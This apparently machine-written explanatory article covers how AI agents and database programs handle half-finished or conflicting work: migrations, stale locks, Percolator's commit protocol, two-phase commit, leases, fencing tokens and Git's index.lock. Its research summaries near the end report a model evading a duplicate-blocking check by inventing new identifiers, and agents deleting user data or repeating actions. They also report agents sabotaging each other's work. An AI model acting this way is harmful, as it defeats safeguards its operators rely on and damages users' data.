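# How an AI agent should act when it finds another agent's unfinished or conflicting work

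## The situation, the four possible responses and the terms used

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a task over many steps, using tools such as commands, file edits and network calls. Many agents now work in shared state, meaning files, records, servers and other things that more than one party can read and change. They find work there that they did not do, such as a half-applied change or an edit that contradicts their own instructions. Database engineers faced much the same problem with ordinary programs and worked out most of the standard answers in the 1970s and 1980s. Those answers rely on programs that finish in a fraction of a second and lose little work if they restart, whereas agents often run for hours.

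Suppose an engineer asks an agent to add a column to a database of ten tables. The agent finds that a migration (a scripted change to a database's structure or contents) has converted six tables to a new format, but four are still in the old one. It also finds a lock next to the script, a small file that is 40 minutes old. A lock signals that one party is using something and others should leave it alone. Whoever began the migration has left no message.

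The agent in this example is the finder, meaning the agent or program that finds work it did not do. The owner is whoever began the migration, and could be a person, a program or another agent. An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. The finder's principal is the engineer, who may not know about the migration.

A migration can stop at six tables out of ten because not every database treats it as one unit. A transaction is a group of changes meant to take effect all together or not at all. In the standard example, which PostgreSQL's *Transactions* also uses, a bank payment changes both accounts' balances or neither, and nobody else sees the steps in between. According to the *Migrations* page in the manual for Django, a framework for building websites, PostgreSQL and SQLite run a whole migration inside one transaction by default, while MySQL and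 Oracle run it without one. On MySQL, somebody has to "manually unpick the changes" after a failure because, as MySQL's *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back* explains, cancelling a transaction does not cancel statements that create, drop or alter tables. An agent that finds six converted tables can therefore conclude that no single transaction covers the migration, since otherwise the partial work would not be visible, and that nothing will clean it up automatically. The agent still can't tell whether the migration has crashed or is still converting the seventh table.

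The lock does not settle that either. Liquibase, a tool that runs migrations, keeps its lock in a database table. According to Liquibase's *What is the DATABASECHANGELOGLOCK table?*, the table records whether the lock is on, when Liquibase granted it and to whom. If Liquibase does not exit cleanly, the lock may stay on after the process holding it has ended, and it is then called stale. But an old lock can also belong to a slow migration, since some table changes on MySQL take time proportional to the number of rows. Atlassian's *Bitbucket Server Does Not Start*, a support page about a code-hosting product, traces one stale lock to a server that someone forced to quit in the middle of a migration. The page advises never killing the process on the assumption that it has hung.

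### Four responses

Deferring means leaving the found work alone, either by waiting or by working elsewhere. If the migration is still running but slow, deferring is enough. The last four tables are converted, the lock is released, and the agent adds its column to a database in one consistent format. If the owner crashed half an hour ago, deferring leaves the database half converted, perhaps for days, and the application that depends on it has to handle two formats in the meantime.

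The finder could instead undo the work by reversing or deleting it. Here it would convert the six tables back to the old format and remove the lock. This helps if the owner gave up on the migration because it was faulty. If the owner is still running, the finder will be converting tables back while the owner converts them forward. Undoing also loses data if customers have placed orders since the change and the old format can't store everything they entered. Some migrations can't be reversed. Django raises an error when someone tries to reverse a migration with an irreversible step, and its manual gives the example of a command that deletes a table.

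Where simple reversal is impossible, engineers use compensation, a new action that cancels the effect of an earlier one. A refund compensates for a charge, although both stay on the statement. A long database transaction holds on to parts of the database and delays everyone else, so *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting it into a sequence of short ones, with other work able to run between them. The database then guarantees that either every short transaction completes or compensating transactions amend the part already done. Microsoft's design guide *Compensating Transaction Pattern* notes that compensation is specific to each application, requires enough information to undo each step, and does not necessarily restore the data to its original state. An owner that planned for failure has the information needed to undo its work, but a finder usually has to reconstruct it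 from whatever the owner left behind, which makes undoing someone else's work riskier than undoing one's own.

An agent escalates when it reports what it found to someone with authority over it and lets them decide what to do. A message to the database team might settle the matter in a minute if somebody there remembers starting the migration. The drawback is delay. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that sends the decision to a higher authority and suspends the agent until an answer comes. If everyone is asleep when the message goes out, escalating has the same effect on the database as deferring.

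An agent can also escalate too late or too early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests coding agents when a fault in their environment interrupts a repair, and it tracks both errors. An over-persistent agent keeps trying after it has enough evidence that it cannot get past the obstacle. An agent makes a premature handoff when it stops before gathering that evidence or abandons a fault it could have repaired. For example, a finder hands off prematurely if it asks the database team whether the migration is still running without first checking the list of running processes.

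The remaining response is to continue, which means either finishing the found work or proceeding with one's own task on top of it. Finishing the last four tables helps if the owner crashed and the company wants the new format, but it does harm if the owner is still running, because two processes then convert the same tables. Adding the column straight away is risky because some migrations rebuild a table by copying its rows into a new one and dropping the old one, as Django does on SQLite. If the finder adds its column to the old table after the rows are copied, the column is lost when that table is dropped.

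The danger of continuing depends heavily on whether the steps are idempotent, meaning that doing a step twice leaves the same result as doing it once. Setting a price to 500 cents is idempotent, but multiplying a price by 100 to convert dollars to cents is not, because a second conversion makes the price a hundred times too high. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents' tool calls. An agent can overwrite a setting twice without harm, but repeating a request to create an entry leaves two entries.

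A finder can often tell which kind of step it faces by reading the script. Django's *How to create database migrations* includes a script that fills only rows whose new field is still empty, 1,000 at a time, and saves each batch in its own transaction. If that script stops halfway, a second run fills only the remaining rows. Another script on the same page goes through every row and, according to the manual, will overwrite the values of records created during the migration.

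Agents seem to repeat finished steps rarely when they have a clear record of what is done. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), six models took over 19 tasks with a structured summary that recorded a completed update, and the model made the update again in 2 of the 114 continuations. Both cases came from one task, in which the update changed the address on an order. That is probably harmless to repeat, but one of the two models then also failed to submit the report, which was the only step left. The finder in the database example has no such record, and even a record can be out of date. *Work Agents* (2026) points out that an outside action may complete before the agent has stored the confirmation, so an agent that resumes work needs to inspect the actual effect before it retries or repairs anything.

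### What the choice turns on

Five questions bear on the choice, and the finder can look up only part of the answer to each.

| Question | What the finder can check | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the owner still working? | Whether a migration process is running; whether a seventh table changes while the finder watches | Whether a silent owner has crashed or is busy somewhere out of sight |
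| Does anyone want the work? | Whether the script is in the project's version history, and who put it there | Whether the company still wants it, or someone stopped it on purpose |
| Can the finder reverse each response? | Whether the script has reverse steps; whether a recent backup exists | What people and programs have already done in reliance on the new tables |
| Who has authority over the work? | Names in the lock or the version history; any written rules | Whether its own principal's request extends to somebody else's migration |
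| What does waiting cost? | Deadlines in its instructions; errors in the application's logs | Who else is waiting, and how badly |

The first question is harder to answer when the owner is an AI agent. A working database process usually leaves traces of activity. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent alternates between actions that take milliseconds and reasoning that takes seconds to minutes. While it reasons, the agent makes no visible changes, so a few quiet minutes are weak evidence that the owner is gone. Forty quiet minutes are stronger evidence, but how strong depends on the size of the tables and what else the owner had to do.

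Authority is easy to confuse with access. An agent with an administrator's password can confirm with one command that the system allows it to delete the lock. This depends only on the system's settings, so the agent still doesn't know whether the owner or the company would agree to the deletion.

Reversibility matters for the finder's own action as well as for the work it found. A finder that waits can still choose any other response later, though it loses time. If it deletes a lock and a second migration starts as a result, putting the lock back does not repair the tables. Yang and colleagues single out sending an email and calling an outside service as actions that no rollback can undo.

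The answers also affect each other. The finder can wait without knowing whether the owner is still running if the delay does little harm, but it may have to act on a guess if the half-converted database is losing orders every minute.

### Stale reads and lost updates

Even a fact that the finder has checked can go out of date. A stale read happens when someone acts on a value that has changed since they read it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one coding agent reads a file of helper functions and starts writing a program that calls `f_A`. Meanwhile, a second agent renames the function to `func_A`. The first agent's program still uses the old name, so it doesn't work, although each agent did its own task correctly. The same thing could happen in the database: the finder counts six converted tables, spends four minutes planning the rest, and then converts the seventh table, which the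 owner had finished three minutes earlier.

In a lost update, two parties start from the same version, and the one who saves last erases the other's changes. Yang and colleagues describe two agents that edit one shared file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug in a different function, and each saves the whole file. Only the later version survives, and neither agent gets an error message. The problem is old, and the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, built a defence against it into the web's protocol. A program can attach a condition to a change, for example that the page has not changed since the program read it, and the server makes the change only if the condition holds.

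Without a defence of this kind, overwriting is almost certain. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a small test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time and silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials. The store kept whatever arrived last, so the result hardly depends on how capable the agents were. The test doesn't measure how often agents collide in ordinary use.

### Why AI agents meet this more than ordinary programs

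Lyu and colleagues note that agents may run for hours or even days, while a typical database transaction lasts milliseconds. A lock that an agent holds for its whole task blocks everyone else for that long, and a value it read at the start can go stale in the hours that follow. Agents also search entire code repositories and list everything on a server, so more of what they rely on can change while they work. What an agent has read stays unchanged in its context, the running text from which the model works, until the agent reads the source again or is notified of the change.

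The agent's instructions are in the same private context, so another agent can see its edits but not the request behind them. *Handoff Debt* (2026), on coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, compares a successor that receives only the repository with one that also receives notes from its predecessor. The notes cover, for example, what the predecessor thought the problem was, which test still fails and what to try next. The successor with only the repository has to work out from the files what its predecessor was trying to do.

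An agent often does not know that other agents are present. Lyu and colleagues cite an audit of over 200 recorded runs of multi-agent systems that attributes more than a third of all failures to misalignment between agents. That category covers more than agents unknowingly acting on the same resource, so the share due to such collisions must be smaller. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents that were at first unaware of each other went on to sabotage each other's work.

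An ordinary program that finds a lock does what its programmers decided in advance. Liquibase, for example, by default checks every ten seconds whether the lock is free and gives up after five minutes. An agent that finds the same lock can also wait, but it can instead read the migration script, look up who wrote it, send that person a message or delete the lock. In most cases nobody has told it which to do.

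## A database client that crashes halfway through a transaction

When Liquibase finds a lock that somebody else holds, it waits and eventually gives up. Percolator, the system Google built to keep its web search index up to date, handles locks left by a crash differently. When a Percolator client (a program that reads and writes the database) finds a crashed client's locks, it clears them itself. It checks one row of the database to determine whether to undo the crashed client's work or finish it.

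Percolator keeps its data in Bigtable, Google's storage system for very large tables. Bigtable can change one row atomically, so other programs see either the whole change or none of it, but it has no transactions that cover several rows. *Large-scale Incremental Processing Using Distributed Transactions and Notifications* (Peng and Dabek, 2010) explains that Percolator adds these through a code library that every client runs. No central server manages the transactions, so if a client crashes, the next client that needs the data it locked has to deal with its unfinished work. This can delay a transaction by tens of seconds. Peng and Dabek accept the delay because a search index can tolerate it, although a database that handles live orders could not.

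### How a Percolator transaction commits

Committing a transaction makes its changes final and visible to everyone. Percolator tracks this with three columns for each value. The data column holds the values, each under a timestamp, which is a number from a server that only counts upwards. The write column holds write records, each pointing to a value that some transaction has committed. An entry in the lock column means that a transaction is in the middle of changing the value.

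A client reading a balance first checks for a lock. If it finds none, it reads the latest write record and follows the pointer to the data. A client therefore never reads a value that has no write record.

In Peng and Dabek's example, Bob has $10 and Joe has $2, and a client starts a transfer of $7 from Bob to Joe at timestamp 7. The client works out the new balances, $3 for Bob and $9 for Joe, and keeps them in memory until it is ready to commit. It then arbitrarily picks one of the two cells, Bob's balance, as the primary.

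In the first phase, the client tries to lock each cell it will change. It gives up if another transaction has committed a change to the cell since timestamp 7, or if the cell is already locked. Otherwise it writes the new balance and a lock in one atomic step. Bob's lock is the primary lock, and Joe's lock contains the location of Bob's.

Once the client has all its locks, it gets a second timestamp, 8. It then replaces the primary lock in Bob's row with a write record, in one atomic change. This is the commit point. Anyone who now reads Bob's balance gets $3, so the rest of the transfer has to go through. The client finishes by replacing Joe's lock with a write record.

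| Moment | Bob's row | Joe's row |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | $10 at 5; write record at 6 pointing to 5 | $2 at 5; write record at 6 pointing to 5 |
| Just before the commit point | also $3 at 7 and the primary lock | also $9 at 7 and a lock pointing to Bob's row |
| Just after the commit point | also $3 at 7 and a write record at 8 pointing to 7; no lock | also $9 at 7 and a lock pointing to Bob's row |
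| Transfer complete | unchanged | also $9 at 7 and a write record at 8 pointing to 7; no lock |

### Undoing one crash and finishing the other

Suppose the client crashes, and a second client then tries to read Joe's balance. Joe's row holds an uncommitted $9 and a lock that points to Bob's row, whether the crash came just before the commit point or just after it. The second client therefore has to look at Bob's row to tell whether the transaction committed.

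If the crash came before the commit point, the primary lock is still in Bob's row. The finder erases it and then erases Joe's lock, which database engineers call rolling back. Bob has $10 again and Joe has $2. The new balances can stay harmlessly in the data column because no write record points to them.

The finder rolls the transfer back even when both new balances are already in the table, because it can't tell whether the owner had locked every cell it meant to change. A lock contains only the location of the primary, with no list of the transaction's other cells. If the owner crashed after locking only Bob's balance, finishing the transfer would take $7 from Bob and give Joe nothing. Rolling back is always safe at this stage because nobody has been able to read the new values.

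Rolling back also does little harm in Percolator's main use. Much of the indexing work consists of small pieces of code that run whenever a certain column changes. A marker shows that a change still needs processing, and Percolator removes it only after the processing transaction has committed. If a finder rolls that transaction back, the marker remains and another worker will pick up the job. The bank transfer in Peng and Dabek's example has no such marker, so somebody would have to request it again.

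If the crash came after the commit point, the finder sees a write record in Bob's row where the primary lock used to be. Other clients may already have read Bob's $3 and acted on it. Erasing Joe's lock would leave Bob with $3 and Joe with $2, and $7 would be missing. The finder therefore rolls forward, completing the transaction by replacing Joe's lock with a write record at timestamp 8, as the owner would have done. Joe then has $9.

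The finder can do this without knowing that the transaction was a transfer or how the owner arrived at $9, because the new balance is already in the table and only needs a write record. The owner locks every cell and writes every new value before the commit point, so no part of the transaction can be missing.

### When the owner was only slow

The finder may be wrong that the owner has crashed. Suppose it reads Bob's row, sees the primary lock and decides to roll back, but the owner then resumes and commits. If the finder still erased Joe's lock, Bob would have paid but Joe would have received nothing.

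Percolator prevents this by making both clients change the primary lock first. Each client checks that the lock is still there and changes it in a single atomic step, so only one can succeed. If the finder erases the lock first, the owner finds its lock gone and aborts. If the owner commits first, the finder finds the write record and rolls the transaction forward.

This means that a client can mistakenly roll back a live owner's transaction without corrupting the data. The owner loses its work and has to start again, so clients look for signs that it is still alive before they roll anything back.

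### When the finder cannot see the decision

Percolator's protocol is a version of two-phase commit, an older method for transactions that span several databases. Percolator records the decision to commit in a row that any client can read, whereas in the classic method the decision may be on a machine that nobody can reach.

*Distributed Recovery*, a chapter of a textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), describes the classic method. A coordinator process asks the other processes, called participants, to vote on the transaction. A participant that votes No aborts its part immediately. Before voting Yes, a participant makes sure it will be able to commit and records its vote in a log that survives a crash. If every vote is Yes, the coordinator decides to commit and tells the participants. Otherwise it tells them to abort.

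A participant that hasn't voted yet can abort on its own, because the transaction cannot commit without its vote. After voting Yes, it has to wait for the coordinator's decision. Suppose Bob is sending $7 to Joe, who uses a different bank, and Joe's bank loses its connection after voting Yes. Bob's bank may have also voted Yes, in which case the coordinator may have decided to commit and the $7 may have already left Bob's account, or Bob's bank may have voted No and the transfer is off. Joe's bank can't tell which happened. If it aborts when the transfer went through, the $7 disappears, and if it commits when the transfer was off, Joe gets $7 that nobody paid.

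The participant can ask the others, using a protocol described in the chapter. If one of them has already learned the decision, the participant follows it. If one of them hasn't voted yet, that one can abort now, which decides the outcome for everybody. But if all the participants it can reach have voted Yes and are waiting too, they all stay blocked until somebody repairs the failure. According to the chapter, no commit protocol can rule out this blocking if communication can fail, or if every site can go down at once.

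Engineers can make blocking less likely by having several machines record the decision. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) proposes a method with 2F+1 coordinators, in which the transaction can proceed as long as F+1 of them are working. With three coordinators, for example, it survives the loss of one. The classic method is the case where F is zero, so the failure of its only coordinator can block everyone.

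### What an in-doubt transaction blocks

A transaction is in doubt when a failure interrupts two-phase commit before a participant receives the outcome. The transaction keeps its locks, which can block other users' reads as well as their changes indefinitely, according to Oracle's *Managing Distributed Transactions*. In Db2, according to IBM's *Resolving indoubt transactions manually*, it also takes up log space and storage, lowers by one the number of transactions that can run at once, and prevents offline backups. PostgreSQL's manual warns that a transaction left in this state interferes with the routine reclaiming of storage and, in extreme cases, could cause the database to shut down to protect itself.

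The Oracle and Db2 manuals usually advise operators to leave in-doubt transactions to automatic recovery, which both databases attempt once the failed machine or connection is back. An operator can instead force the local part of the transaction to commit or roll back, which IBM calls a heuristic decision. IBM recommends doing so "with extreme caution, and only as a last resort". Oracle limits it to cases where the transaction is holding up other work or storage, or where nobody can repair the failure in an acceptable time. Even then, the operator should normally consult the administrators of the other databases. Oracle also requires a broader privilege to force another user's transaction than to force one's own.

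The operator should commit or abort to match the other databases. IBM's *Resolving remote DBMS indoubt units of recovery*, written for Db2 on mainframes, says that the operator must determine whether the coordinator committed or aborted. A wrong guess leaves some databases with the change and others without it. IBM's *When to force commit and rollback operations and when to cancel resynchronization* calls this result "heuristic mixed" and says the operator is responsible for checking every other location and making the records consistent again. To do that on Db2, somebody has to understand the application's logic, identify the affected data, and either restore the database to an earlier point or correct the changes by hand.

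Oracle's manual gives an example with three databases, `warehouse`, `sales` and `hq`. Users of `warehouse` get errors because an in-doubt transaction has locked the inventory data. The administrator there looks up the transaction and finds that `warehouse` is ready to commit and waiting for instructions. A comment on the transaction, "Sales/New Order/Trans_type 10B", shows what kind of work it is. The connection records lead to `sales`, which coordinates the transaction but is also waiting, and from there to `hq`, which has committed. The administrators can now safely force `sales` and `warehouse` to commit as well.

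This investigation resembles what a Percolator client does when it follows Joe's lock to Bob's row. In Oracle, one database, the commit point site, commits before the others, so it has a record of the outcome even if the others never receive it. A Percolator client can read Bob's row directly, and can decide the outcome itself if the owner hasn't. Oracle's administrator, however, may have to telephone a colleague at another site, and can do little more than guess if the only database with a record of the outcome is down.

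An application can also prepare for a wrong guess. In another of Oracle's examples, a transaction moves an employee's record from one database to another. It attaches advice to commit the step that adds the record and to roll back the step that deletes it. If administrators force both parts without talking to each other and follow the advice, the company ends up at worst with two copies of the record rather than none.

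### A case where finishing someone else's work is routine

Percolator clients clean up after each other only when something has gone wrong, but some programs finish each other's work as part of normal operation. Programmers call this helping, and it is common in lock-free data structures, which let several processes change the same memory without locks.

*Simple, Fast, and Practical Non-Blocking and Blocking Concurrent Queue Algorithms* (Michael and Scott, 1996) gives a well-known example, a queue built as a chain of items in which each item points to the next. Two pointers, Head and Tail, mark the front and end of the chain. To add an item, a process links it to the last item in the chain and then moves Tail to the new item. A process that stops between these two steps leaves Tail one item behind.

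Say the last item is B. One process links a new item, C, after it and then stalls, so Tail still points to B. A second process has to add D. It follows Tail to B and finds that B is already linked to C. It moves Tail to C itself and then adds D, without waiting for the stalled process or trying to remove C.

The second process moves Tail with an instruction called compare-and-swap, which takes a memory location, an expected value, and a new value. In one atomic step, it stores the new value only if the location still holds the expected one. When the first process resumes, it tries to change Tail from B to C. Tail no longer points to B, so the instruction changes nothing. The first process doesn't check whether the instruction succeeded, because Tail has moved past B either way.

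It makes no difference here whether the first process was dead or slow. Michael and Scott prove that as long as some process is running and trying to use the queue, some operation will complete within a finite number of steps. Processes that remove items from the queue also move a lagging Tail forward, since otherwise it could point to an item no longer in the queue.

Linking C to the chain has the same role as Percolator's commit point. Once C is linked, it is part of the queue, and the only step left is to move Tail. If the first process had crashed before linking C, no other process would have known about C. A helper therefore never has to decide whether to undo the insertion or finish it.

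The atomic check has to be right, and it is easy to get wrong. When Michael and Scott tested an earlier queue by another researcher, they found a sequence of events in which one slow process made the queue lose an item permanently. Compare-and-swap can also fail if a value changes from A to B and back to A after a process reads it, because the swap then succeeds as if nothing had changed. Michael and Scott add a counter that goes up with every change, which makes this mistake extremely unlikely, though still possible. In Percolator, a transaction's owner avoids the problem by checking for a lock with its own start timestamp, which later transactions don't reuse.

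### Whether an AI agent's unfinished work meets the same conditions

Finishing someone else's work is safe in Percolator and the queue because the shared data shows what the owner intended to do, the remaining step is idempotent, and an atomic check guards that step. An AI agent's half-finished work usually lacks at least one of these properties.

The intention is often missing because it is in the agent's private context. A system can require agents to record each action before they take it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, uses such records to sort the actions that a crash has interrupted. If there is no record, the agent never sent the action to the outside service. If there is a record but the system can confirm that the agent hadn't started sending the action, the system can safely abandon it. If the agent may have started sending it, the outcome stays unknown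 unless the outside service can provide evidence such as a receipt. An agent that finds this last kind of record is in much the same position as Joe's bank.

Agents also have trouble with idempotence, even when they resume their own work. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines recorded runs of agents that write code to operate simulated applications such as a shop. Sometimes a block of code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent rewrote the block and carried on. The agent did harm in 30 of the 143 such cases with a clear outcome. Adjusted for how the cases were sampled, the estimated rate of harm is about 25% (95% interval 16% to 34%). In 20 of the 30 harmful cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. In the others, it deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

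Nearly all of these cases come from the shopping application, and most involve older or small models, so the rate may not hold for the best current ones. Some of the new mistakes could also have happened without the failure. An agent that finds another's unfinished work might well do worse, because it would lack the instructions and earlier code that these agents could still see, but the study doesn't test this.

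The usual way to make a step idempotent is to give each operation an identifier. If the same identifier arrives twice, the service returns the earlier result instead of repeating the operation. Trofimov and Novikov let a small model supply its own identifiers in a pilot with 17 cases. The model did harm in 6 cases without identifiers and in 5 with them, which is no detectable difference. It tended to invent a new identifier when it repeated an operation. In part of the pilot, the researchers assigned identifiers to the work already done. The system then refused three attempts to repeat that work, but the model got around each refusal by choosing another identifier.

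Software can instead derive the identifier from the content of the request. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a set of business tools that do this for every change and, by default, treat a matching request within 24 hours as a repeat. This would catch many duplicates, but two requests with the same content can be different operations. If a customer adds a product to a shopping cart, empties the cart and then decides to add the product again, the second request to add it is legitimate. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that matching by content would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful cases. It would also have matched changes that the task required in 30 cases, most of which were harmless without content matching.

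Blocking duplicates does not tell the finder whether the original action took effect, either. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted agents' actions at chosen moments and tried different combinations of safeguards. The full set included a log of actions, protection against duplicates, and a check with the target system after a crash to see whether the action had taken effect. In 200 trials that involved a crash or a repeated request, it produced no repeated effects, compared with 117 for each of the simpler set-ups. Without the check there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the effect, the system could not determine whether the action had happened. The check corresponds to reading Percolator's primary row. The full set handled about a seventh as many actions in a given time as the simplest set-up. Xu used one machine and a purpose-built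 target that allowed this check, which many outside services do not.

The atomic check is the hardest property to obtain. Percolator can settle a whole transaction by changing one row because all of its data is in Bigtable. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that one agent's task may include a change to a code repository, a write to a database and a call to another company's service. Each can succeed or fail separately, and no single row determines the outcome of all three. As an idea for future research, the paper proposes giving a fresh agent a record of what its predecessor read and changed, so that it can try to recover from there.

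Agents also differ from database clients in how much they have decided by the time they crash. A Percolator client works out every new value before it writes any of them, so another client that finds the unfinished transaction and rolls it forward has no decisions to make. An agent usually acts, looks at the result and then chooses its next step. If it stops halfway, it may not have chosen the remaining steps. A successor can continue towards the same goal, but it would have to choose those steps itself.

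Developers can make agents work more like Percolator by holding back an agent's changes until a whole block of work has succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov mention this option but don't evaluate it. Holding back changes suits edits to files and records better than emails or payments, which have to leave the system at some point.

The half-finished database migration from the opening example is in between. The script shows which steps remain. Even if it fills only empty rows, like Django's idempotent example, running it again may not be safe while the owner is still working. Two copies of the script could pick the same empty row before either had filled it, and the later value would overwrite the earlier one. To prevent that, the script would have to check that a row is still empty and fill it in one atomic step. Even then, the migration has no equivalent of a commit point that would show the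 agent that finds it whether to finish the job or undo it.

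## A lock whose holder has gone silent

Without a commit point to consult, the agent that finds the half-finished migration has more need to know whether the owner is still working, but on a network it can't know this for certain. If it messages the owner's machine and gets no answer, the owner may have crashed, it may have paused and be about to continue, or it may be running normally while the network delays the message or the reply. The finder can't tell these cases apart. A crash becomes more likely the longer the silence lasts, but silence never proves one, because a longer delay is always possible.

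Delays are sometimes long enough to cause trouble. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, points out that some programs stop completely while they reclaim unused memory, and that this has occasionally taken several minutes. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. A program can also stall because of a slow disk or because somebody suspended it by accident.

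A timeout is how long a program waits before it treats the other side as gone. Kleppmann calls it "just a guess that something is wrong". A short timeout takes locks away from owners that are only slow, while a long one lets a crashed owner block everyone else for longer. In the designs Kleppmann prefers, and in Percolator, a wrong guess can slow the system down but can't corrupt its data.

### Leases

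An ordinary lock lasts until its owner releases it, so a crash can leave it in place indefinitely. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed giving the holder its rights for only a limited period. They designed leases for workstations that keep copies of files from a central server. For example, a workstation fetches the program `latex` with a 10-second lease. During those 10 seconds it can use its copy without checking whether the file has changed, because the server won't change the file without its approval. When somebody installs a new version, the server asks each leaseholder to approve the change. If a leaseholder doesn't answer, the server waits for that lease to expire before making the change.

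The server doesn't need to determine whether the silent workstation has crashed, because both machines had the lease's end time from the start.

A longer lease reduces the number of messages, but it lets a crashed workstation delay changes to a file for longer. If a workstation reads a file R times a second on average and its lease lasts t seconds, each request to the server covers the read that prompted it and about Rt more, so the number of requests falls to 1/(1 + Rt) of what it would be without leases. Gray and Cheriton measured an R of 0.864, so a 10-second lease cuts requests to about a tenth. A 30-second lease would cut them to about 4%, but an unreachable workstation could hold up a change for 30 seconds.

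Leases also depend on clocks. The holder has to stop relying on its lease slightly before it expires, to allow for the time the lease took to arrive and for any difference between its clock and the server's. If the server's clock runs too fast or the holder's runs too slow, the server may change a file while the holder still relies on the old copy. The opposite errors only cause extra requests.

### An owner that wakes up and keeps writing

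Even with perfect clocks, an owner can lose its lease without noticing. In Kleppmann's example, client 1 takes a lease on a file in shared storage, reads the file and then pauses. The lease expires during the pause, and client 2 takes a new lease, changes the file and saves it. Client 1 then resumes and overwrites client 2's version with its own. Client 2's changes are lost, even though the lease service worked correctly.

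Client 1 could check the time just before it writes, but it might pause between the check and the write. The network could also delay the write until after the lease has expired. Kleppmann notes that HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

His solution is a fencing token, a number that increases every time a client acquires the lock. Suppose client 1 gets token 33 and then pauses. Client 2 gets token 34 and sends it to the storage with its write. When client 1 resumes and sends its write with token 33, the storage rejects it because it has already processed a write with token 34. This works even if nobody knows whether client 1 is dead and client 1 doesn't know that it paused.

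The storage can reject token 33 only after it has received token 34. Suppose client 2 has read the file but not yet saved it when client 1's late write arrives. If only writes carry tokens, the storage accepts client 1's change, and client 2 then overwrites it. Kleppmann advises enforcing tokens on every access under the lock. Client 2's read would then carry token 34, and the storage would reject client 1's write.

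### The dispute over Redlock

Kleppmann's post criticized Redlock, a locking method built on the data store Redis. A Redlock client asks several independent Redis servers for the lock, typically five, and holds it if a majority grant it. Each server's grant expires automatically.

Kleppmann objected that Redlock identifies each lock with a random value, so the storage can't check which of two locks is newer. He also argued that Redlock relies too much on clocks. Suppose client 1 gets the lock from servers A, B and C, and then C's clock jumps forward, which makes C's grant expire early. Client 2 can now get the lock from C, D and E, and both clients will act as if they hold it.

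Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and Redlock and writes as antirez (2016), replied the next day. He argued that people need distributed locks mainly when they have no other control over the resource, for example when a program moves a physical object or calls an outside service. Fencing doesn't help there because nothing compares the tokens. Sanfilippo also argued that Redlock's random value is enough where the storage can make a check. A client first stores its value next to the data, and its later write succeeds only if that value is still there.

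Sanfilippo conceded that Redis should measure time with a clock that nobody can set forwards or back, but he rejected the rest of Kleppmann's criticism about timing. A Redlock client checks the time before and after it collects the grants, so it can detect if it paused too long between the two checks. If it pauses after the second check, it can still keep working after its lock has expired. Sanfilippo accepted this and pointed out that every lock that expires has this problem. Kleppmann added a note to his post saying that the reply made "some good points" but that he stood by his conclusions.

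The two still disagreed about how far to trust clocks, but neither disputed that an owner can keep working after its lock has expired. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a later summary on Sanfilippo's website, states that both men consider fencing tokens the stronger guarantee when the resource supports them. In his original reply, however, Sanfilippo called the token solution unrealistic.

How much this matters depends on what the lock is for. Kleppmann separates locks that only prevent duplicate work, where a failure might cost a few cents, from locks that protect correctness, where a failure could lose data or give a patient the wrong dose. An agent that takes over an expired lock on a test run risks little. If the lock covers sending a customer an email, the previous owner may resume and send a second one, and the email system has no token to check.

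### Taking the lock and trusting the work

On a single machine, whoever finds a lock can tell for certain whether its owner is dead, because the operating system tracks which programs are running. POSIX, the standard that Unix-like systems follow, uses this in the robust mutex. A mutex is a lock that threads, parts of a program that run side by side, use to take turns with shared memory. If a thread dies while holding an ordinary mutex, the others may wait forever. With a robust mutex, a thread that has only paused keeps the lock, but if it dies, the next thread that requests the lock gets it along with the code `EOWNERDEAD`, which warns that the last owner died and the data may be inconsistent.

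Say a program keeps a list of orders and their total value in shared memory. One thread adds a $40 order to the list and dies before it updates the total. The next thread gets the lock with the code `EOWNERDEAD`, recalculates the total from the list and calls a function that marks the data as consistent. If it can't repair the data, it can release the lock without calling that function. Every later attempt to take the lock then fails with `ENOTRECOVERABLE`, so no thread uses the bad data by mistake.

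The warning separates whether the finder may take the lock from whether the work under it is sound. An expired lease gives the finder permission to take over, but neither the expiry nor deleting a stale lock file shows whether the owner left a file half written.

### Git's index.lock and Terraform's state lock

Coding agents often encounter a lock file called `index.lock`. Git records what will go into the next saved version of a project in a file called the index. To change the index, a Git command first creates `index.lock`, which it can't do if that file already exists. According to Git's documentation, the command then writes the new contents into the lock file and renames it to replace the index. If the command crashes before the rename, the old index is intact, but a command that was switching to another version may have replaced only some of the project's other files.

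Deleting the lock of a command that is still running is more dangerous. A second command can then create its own `index.lock` and start writing to it. When the first command finishes, it renames whatever file is now called `index.lock`, so the second command's half-written contents may become the index.

Git's traditional error message lists the steps in a safe order: check that every Git process has ended, try again, and remove the file by hand only if that fails. It mentions an editor opened by `git commit` as a possible owner, so an old lock may just mean somebody left an editor open. *lockfile* (Casaretto, 2026) proposed recording the owner's process number in a second file, and the release notes for Git 2.54 include this option. A command that finds the lock can then check whether the process still exists. If it doesn't, Git reports that the lock "appears to be stale". If it does, Git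 warns that the number may now belong to an unrelated program, because operating systems reuse process numbers.

The option is off by default, so an agent usually has to look for running Git processes itself. Even when it is on, the file contains only a process number and doesn't identify the machine. If two agents share a folder but run in separate containers, each with its own process numbers, the check can report that the lock's owner is gone when it is still running.

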